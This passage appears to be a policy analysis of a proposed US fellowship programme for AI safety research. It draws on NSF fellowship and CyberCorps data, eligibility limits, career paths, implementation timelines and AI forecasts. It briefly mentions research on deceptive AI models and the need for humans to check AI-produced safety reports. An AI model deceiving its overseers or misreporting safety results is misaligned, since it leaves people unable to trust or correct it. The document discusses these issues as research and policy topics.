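- They were 5.7 points more likely to take a postdoc as their first job, and 4.3 points more likely to take an academic research job of any kind.
- They were not clearly more likely to get a tenure-track post, the usual route to becoming a permanent professor.
- They published more papers, received more citations and worked with more co-authors.

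Ten million dollars would fund about 60 three-year fellowships. If the same effects applied to safety fellows, one or two more would finish a doctorate and two or three more would go into academic research. Most of the others would have had similar careers without the award.

The comparison may exaggerate the fellowship's effect, because reviewers preferred the winners for reasons that may not show up in the data. It may also hide some of the effect, because an honorable mention may itself help a student's career. Most of the students who missed out had jobs as research or teaching assistants, so the study compares two ways of paying for a doctorate and can't show what happens when a fellowship persuades someone to start one instead of taking a job. All of these students applied long before AI companies began hiring on today's scale.

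Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016) found that in biomedical science, research assistants were more likely than fellows to go on to research careers. Assistants work closely with a professor, and fellows, who have their own funding, might miss that training. But Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that NSF's fellows were more likely than the comparison group to publish with their advisers, so this may not be a serious problem. H.R. 9334 would reduce the risk further by requiring fellows to work in a team with AI researchers.

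The biggest gap in the evidence for a safety fellowship is that Graddy-Reed and colleagues didn't measure whether the money changed what students studied. NSF's general fellowship would be a poor test of this anyway, because it lets students choose almost any scientific topic. A fellowship limited to trustworthy AI could change more students' topics, or it could mostly support students who had already chosen that field.

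If NSF funded a safety fellowship, it could check fellows' research topics within a few years but would have to wait a decade to evaluate their careers. NORC's *Evaluation of the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (2014) also compared fellows with applicants who received honorable mentions, using a large survey from 2012. Most of the recent fellows were still in graduate school at the time, according to NORC (2015), so the answers about careers came mainly from people who had won their awards much earlier.

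### Where CyberCorps graduates go

CyberCorps, the scholarship-for-service programme for cybersecurity, controls careers more directly because its graduates owe the government a period of work. NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) reports a placement rate of 95.3 per cent as of October 2025. Since 2015, just over 80 per cent of the graduates who found qualifying work have started within six months of graduating.

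The placement rate leaves out graduates who are still looking for a job. NSF's table gives a total of 410 such graduates, but its yearly figures add up to only 210. Including them would lower the rate to between 88 and 91 per cent. The rate also covers everyone since 2001, so it obscures the trouble recent students have had finding jobs. Among students who enrolled in 2021, the table lists 155 as placed and 86 as still looking.

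Very few of these graduates become researchers in the usual sense. From 2018 to 2025, about 55 per cent earned master's degrees, 40 per cent bachelor's degrees and 3.5 per cent doctorates. NSF lists 16 graduates, out of more than 4,700 placed, who became university teachers. CSET found that the professors who run CyberCorps projects wanted room for more doctoral students and wanted NSF to consider measures of success other than placing every graduate in the federal government. Both changes would also make sense for AI safety, where much of the work needs research training and takes place outside government.

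### When the government stops hiring

A scholarship for service works only if the government has jobs to offer. From February 2025, CyberCorps students began losing offers from agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). Graduates who don't find a qualifying job within 18 months normally have to repay the scholarship as a loan. Jobs with government contractors don't qualify, even when the work is similar. One master's student at Indiana University expected to owe $150,000, on top of more than $100,000 from an earlier degree.

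By that autumn, more than 200 students had organised to ask for help. Several told CyberScoop that they regretted joining (*Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*). NSF paused new enrolments until January 2026. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, promised a "mass deferment" of the job deadlines but didn't say how long it would last, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025).

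The trouble continued into 2026, when the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, cancelled its summer internships for CyberCorps students after telling applicants in February that it would have 100 places. An OPM official said the office would place "nearly all" eligible participants within a couple of months, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. In the 2 June memo *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) counted 1,829 technology candidates whom agencies could hire immediately. That number includes people from other programmes, so it doesn't show how many CyberCorps graduates were still waiting.

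Fellows under H.R. 9334 would owe no service, so a hiring freeze couldn't leave them in debt. This is a good reason to prefer its approach for safety research, because the government has few jobs in the field. Many of those jobs are at CAISI, where H.R. 9363 would limit the hiring of technical experts. If Congress wanted a service requirement, it could count work at universities and nonprofits, and cancel the debt when no suitable job exists. Some CyberCorps students have suggested this kind of debt cancellation for their own programme.

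The government may need more of these people than it is hiring. Before the cuts, NSF (2024) reported to Congress that agencies would need 75 to 112 new AI staff with doctorates in 2028 if demand grew moderately. If past trends continued, about 15 new AI PhDs would join the government that year. The report listed "oversight and safety" among the areas likely to need people.

### Who could not apply

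Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents could hold a fellowship under H.R. 9334. According to NSF, citizens and permanent residents earned about 40 per cent of US doctorates in computer science in 2022. The eligible share was 24 per cent among doctorates that universities recorded specifically as AI, but that figure covers only 37 doctorates at five universities.

Few people would be eligible. North American universities awarded 436 doctorates with a specialty in AI in 2022, and about 175 of those graduates would have qualified at an eligibility rate of 40 per cent. NSF projected that the eligible number would reach 300 in 2028, on the generous assumption that doctorates would grow as fast as bachelor's degrees had. A class of 60 safety fellows a year would equal a fifth of the eligible AI doctorates projected for 2028, or a third of those in 2022. The bill allows any discipline,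 so NSF could find more candidates in psychology, mathematics and other fields, but it might struggle to fill a much larger programme with people who had strong AI skills.

Research assistantships don't have this problem. A professor with an ordinary NSF grant can usually hire the best available student, regardless of nationality. The NIST testing awards in H.R. 9334 could also pay foreign students, because the amendment that created them doesn't restrict who works on a project. For the same money, grants would therefore let safety projects choose from many more people.

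The citizenship rule may exclude fewer people in practice than the 60 per cent suggests. If a US student wins a fellowship, the professor no longer has to pay that student out of a grant and can use the money to hire a foreign student. The laboratory then has two people working on safety instead of one. This works only if the professor already has a grant and spends the savings on safety.

There is a reasonable argument for the rule in programmes that train government staff. When NSF interviewed people at federal agencies about AI hiring, those from three agencies said that only citizens could fill certain sensitive posts. The argument is weaker for H.R. 9334, whose fellows would have no duty to work for the government. A foreign student who invented and published a better test for deception would help US agencies and companies as much as an American student would.

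### Is a researcher who joins a company a loss?

About 71 per cent of people who earned AI doctorates at North American universities in 2022 went to work for companies, and 20 per cent went into academia, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. In 2011 the shares were about 41 per cent each. Most of the 2022 graduates chose their jobs before ChatGPT set off a rush to hire AI researchers, so the share going to companies may have risen since.

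Pay is an obvious reason. CyberCorps graduates with doctorates earned about $115,000 on average in their government jobs between 2020 and 2025, and leading AI companies often pay several times as much. Companies also have far more computing power and their own unreleased models to study.

If NSF funded 60 fellows and they followed these patterns, about 48 would finish their doctorates. Of those, 34 would join companies and 10 would stay in academia. Whether Congress should count the 34 as a loss depends on the work they do at those companies.

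A graduate trained with federal money may do more for safety on a company's safety team than at a university. Someone who studied deception in small open models could study it in the company's latest model, with access to internal activity that outsiders can't see. If the research leads the company to fix a problem before release, the public benefits even when the work is never published.

But the company controls the work, and can keep an unwelcome result private, move the researcher to a product team, or close the safety team. Without the fellowship, it might have hired another qualified person for the same job, so the fellowship may have added less than it seems to. A graduate who uses an understanding of models' inner workings mainly to make them more powerful would not help safety and might harm it.

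Universities also need some of these graduates as teachers. The main obstacle to expanding AI education that universities described to NSF was hiring and keeping faculty. A professor who takes on one doctoral student a year and trains each for five years will have produced about ten researchers after 15 years. A researcher at a company may mentor colleagues but seldom trains students from the beginning.

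This multiplying effect takes time, so its value depends on how soon AI can do the work of human researchers. If that is 15 years away, a new professor is probably the most valuable result a fellowship could have, but if it is three years away, a graduate with access to a leading model can do more. H.R. 9334 suits either case because it allows placements at companies without requiring fellows to work there afterwards.

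### Four years from a law to an award

NSF's newest scholarship programme for AI gives some idea of how long a fellowship law might take to work. The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law on 9 August 2022, authorized a scholarship-for-service programme in AI. As the U.S. Code's *Graduate STEM education* shows, NSF first had to report to Congress within a year on whether such a programme was needed. After that it could set one up but didn't have to. Events then went as follows:

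- In August 2024, a year late, NSF sent Congress the report, which said the programme was needed.
- In February 2026 it published its first call for proposals under the name CyberAICorps.
- On 28 July 2026 NSF announced the first awards, which MeriTalk says went to 14 universities.

CyberAICorps grew out of the 2022 Act, since NSF says the report to Congress led it to add AI to CyberCorps and change the name. But it is narrower than the programme in the Act, which would train AI staff for any kind of government work and award separate fellowships to master's and doctoral students. CyberAICorps concentrates on using AI for cybersecurity and on securing AI systems, as the 2024 report had recommended for the first stage.

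Some of this training is close to AI safety. Before the name change, CyberCorps paid for six new courses at three universities, including one on AI alignment and one on resisting manipulation. A student who learned to attack and defend AI systems could later work on robustness. But most scholars will probably become security staff, as their predecessors did.

Nearly four years passed between the law and the first awards. NSF spent two years on the report and another 18 months preparing the call, during which a new administration took office and the agency lost many of its staff. The competition took less than six months. H.R. 9334 doesn't require a report first, so NSF could move faster, but the bill sets no deadline.

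### A timeline for a law passed in 2027

The table assumes that the President signs a bill like H.R. 9334 in June 2027. At an ordinary pace, NSF would make the first awards about 15 months later. The slower column uses the interval between the CHIPS and Science Act and the first CyberAICorps awards. Both columns assume that new doctoral students need five or six years to finish.

| Step | Ordinary pace | CyberAICorps pace |
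|---|---|---|
| NSF makes its first awards to universities | September 2028 | Mid-2031 |
| Postdocs and current doctoral students begin fellowships | January 2029 | September 2031 |
| New doctoral students begin | September 2029 | September 2032 |
| Students who were halfway through finish | About the end of 2031 | 2034 |
| New doctoral students finish | 2034–35 | 2037–38 |

Even the ordinary pace depends on NSF having money as soon as the bill passes. If NSF had to wait for a regular appropriation, and Congress passed it in March 2028 instead of by October 2027, the first awards might not come until 2029. Universities would then probably miss that year's admissions and start their new students in 2030.

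Fellows would start contributing before their fellowships ended. Doctoral students in AI often publish in their second year, and a postdoc who already knows how to run experiments could have a first result within months. At the ordinary pace, the programme might produce its first papers in late 2029.

### Would AI get there first?

Forecasts published in November 2026 differ greatly on how useful those dates would be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. If Patel is right, AI would match the best AI researchers around the time NSF chose its first universities, and the best experts in every field four or five years before the first new doctoral students graduated.

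Ege Erdil, a researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks later, he gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. A student who finished in 2034 could then work for about six years before it arrived. But he also gave a roughly 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even with his much later median estimate, there is a real chance that the programme's first postdocs would start too late.

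These are two people's judgements, which can change quickly. Earlier in 2026 Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he changed his view largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. A prominent forecaster may move a prediction by several years in less time than it takes to set up a fellowship, so Congress would be unwise to plan around a single date.

The case against new doctoral fellowships is that if AI can soon do most research, a dollar spent training someone for 2034 is worth less than a dollar spent on experiments in 2028. AI systems could then do the safety research faster and more cheaply than a student. A student might also spend years learning methods for today's models that don't work on later ones.

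On the last point, supporters of training can reasonably reply that a doctorate teaches people to design fair tests and notice wrong explanations, skills that will outlast any one model. They can also argue that people will still have to decide whether to trust safety research done by AI. If a company's AI system reported that the next version was honest, the company would need a way to check the report without relying on the same system. Regulators and independent auditors would also need people with these skills.

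This argument weakens as AI systems improve, because their work becomes harder to check. A human researcher may be able to verify a clever experiment they couldn't have invented, just as checking a proof is often easier than finding one. But if AI systems far exceed the best human researchers, someone who has just finished a doctorate may not be able to follow the work at all. Human checking is probably most valuable in the years around when AI catches up, and a fellow who starts in 2029 is more likely to be ready for those years than one who graduates in 2035.

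Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress also favours funding some training. If progress is slow and Congress has funded no training, it can't quickly make up for the missing years. If progress is fast and Congress has spent $10 million a year on fellowships, it will have wasted a small part of the science budget, though it will still have paid for some useful research. The possibility of fast progress is mainly a reason to fund people who can contribute early, instead of putting all the money into new doctorates.

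### Faster ways to add safety researchers

H.R. 9334 already lets NSF start with people who are further along in their training, because it doesn't limit fellowships to new students. Its three years of support would fit the second half of a doctorate well. NSF could reserve the first round for current doctoral students and postdocs, then add new students in later rounds. The main drawback is that students halfway through a doctorate have usually settled on a topic, so NSF would have to favour those who were willing to change it or who already worked in a related area.

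Supplements to existing grants could be faster still. A supplement adds money to a grant that reviewers have already approved, and NSF can often award a small one without outside review. For example, a professor with a grant on robustness could use a supplement to pay a student for a year of experiments on deceptive models. In 2024 CyberCorps and another NSF programme held a competition for supplements on microelectronics education and funded nearly 20 for about $5 million, or roughly $250,000 each.

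A short amendment to H.R. 9334 could extend its supplements for AI skills training to research on AI safety. The supplements would need to be much larger than those in a similar pilot in the U.S. Code, which caps each professional development supplement at $2,000, enough to pay for a trip to an experienced safety group but not for a year's research. Supplements also go only to people who already have grants, and they may be tempted to relabel their existing work as safety research.

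Mid-career awards would go to people who already know how to do research. A computer security specialist might need a year to move into AI safety, compared with five or six for a new student. The 2022 Act allows AI professors on sabbatical to receive its scholarships, and NSF suggested funding professors who want to move into AI from other fields. H.R. 9334's postdoctoral fellowships, however, exclude anyone who earned a doctorate more than five years earlier. Raising that limit to 15 years would make many more experienced scientists eligible, although established researchers usually want a lot of money to change fields.

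Short placements can help people find out whether the work suits them. In the summer of 2025, when many CyberCorps students were losing government internships, 27 universities gave 76 of them paid research projects with a faculty mentor. A similar summer program in AI safety could recruit students before they chose a doctoral topic, and it would cost far less per person than a fellowship. It would produce little research, and some students would decide against the field, but they would find that out before spending years on it.

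Prizes need no training period. NSF could announce a contest on detecting deceptive models as soon as it had the rules and the money, and researchers could start work the next day. But a prize can attract only people who already have the skills, and most of them have other jobs. A fellowship could pay a postdoc's salary while they worked on an entry, so prizes and fellowships would work better together than alone.
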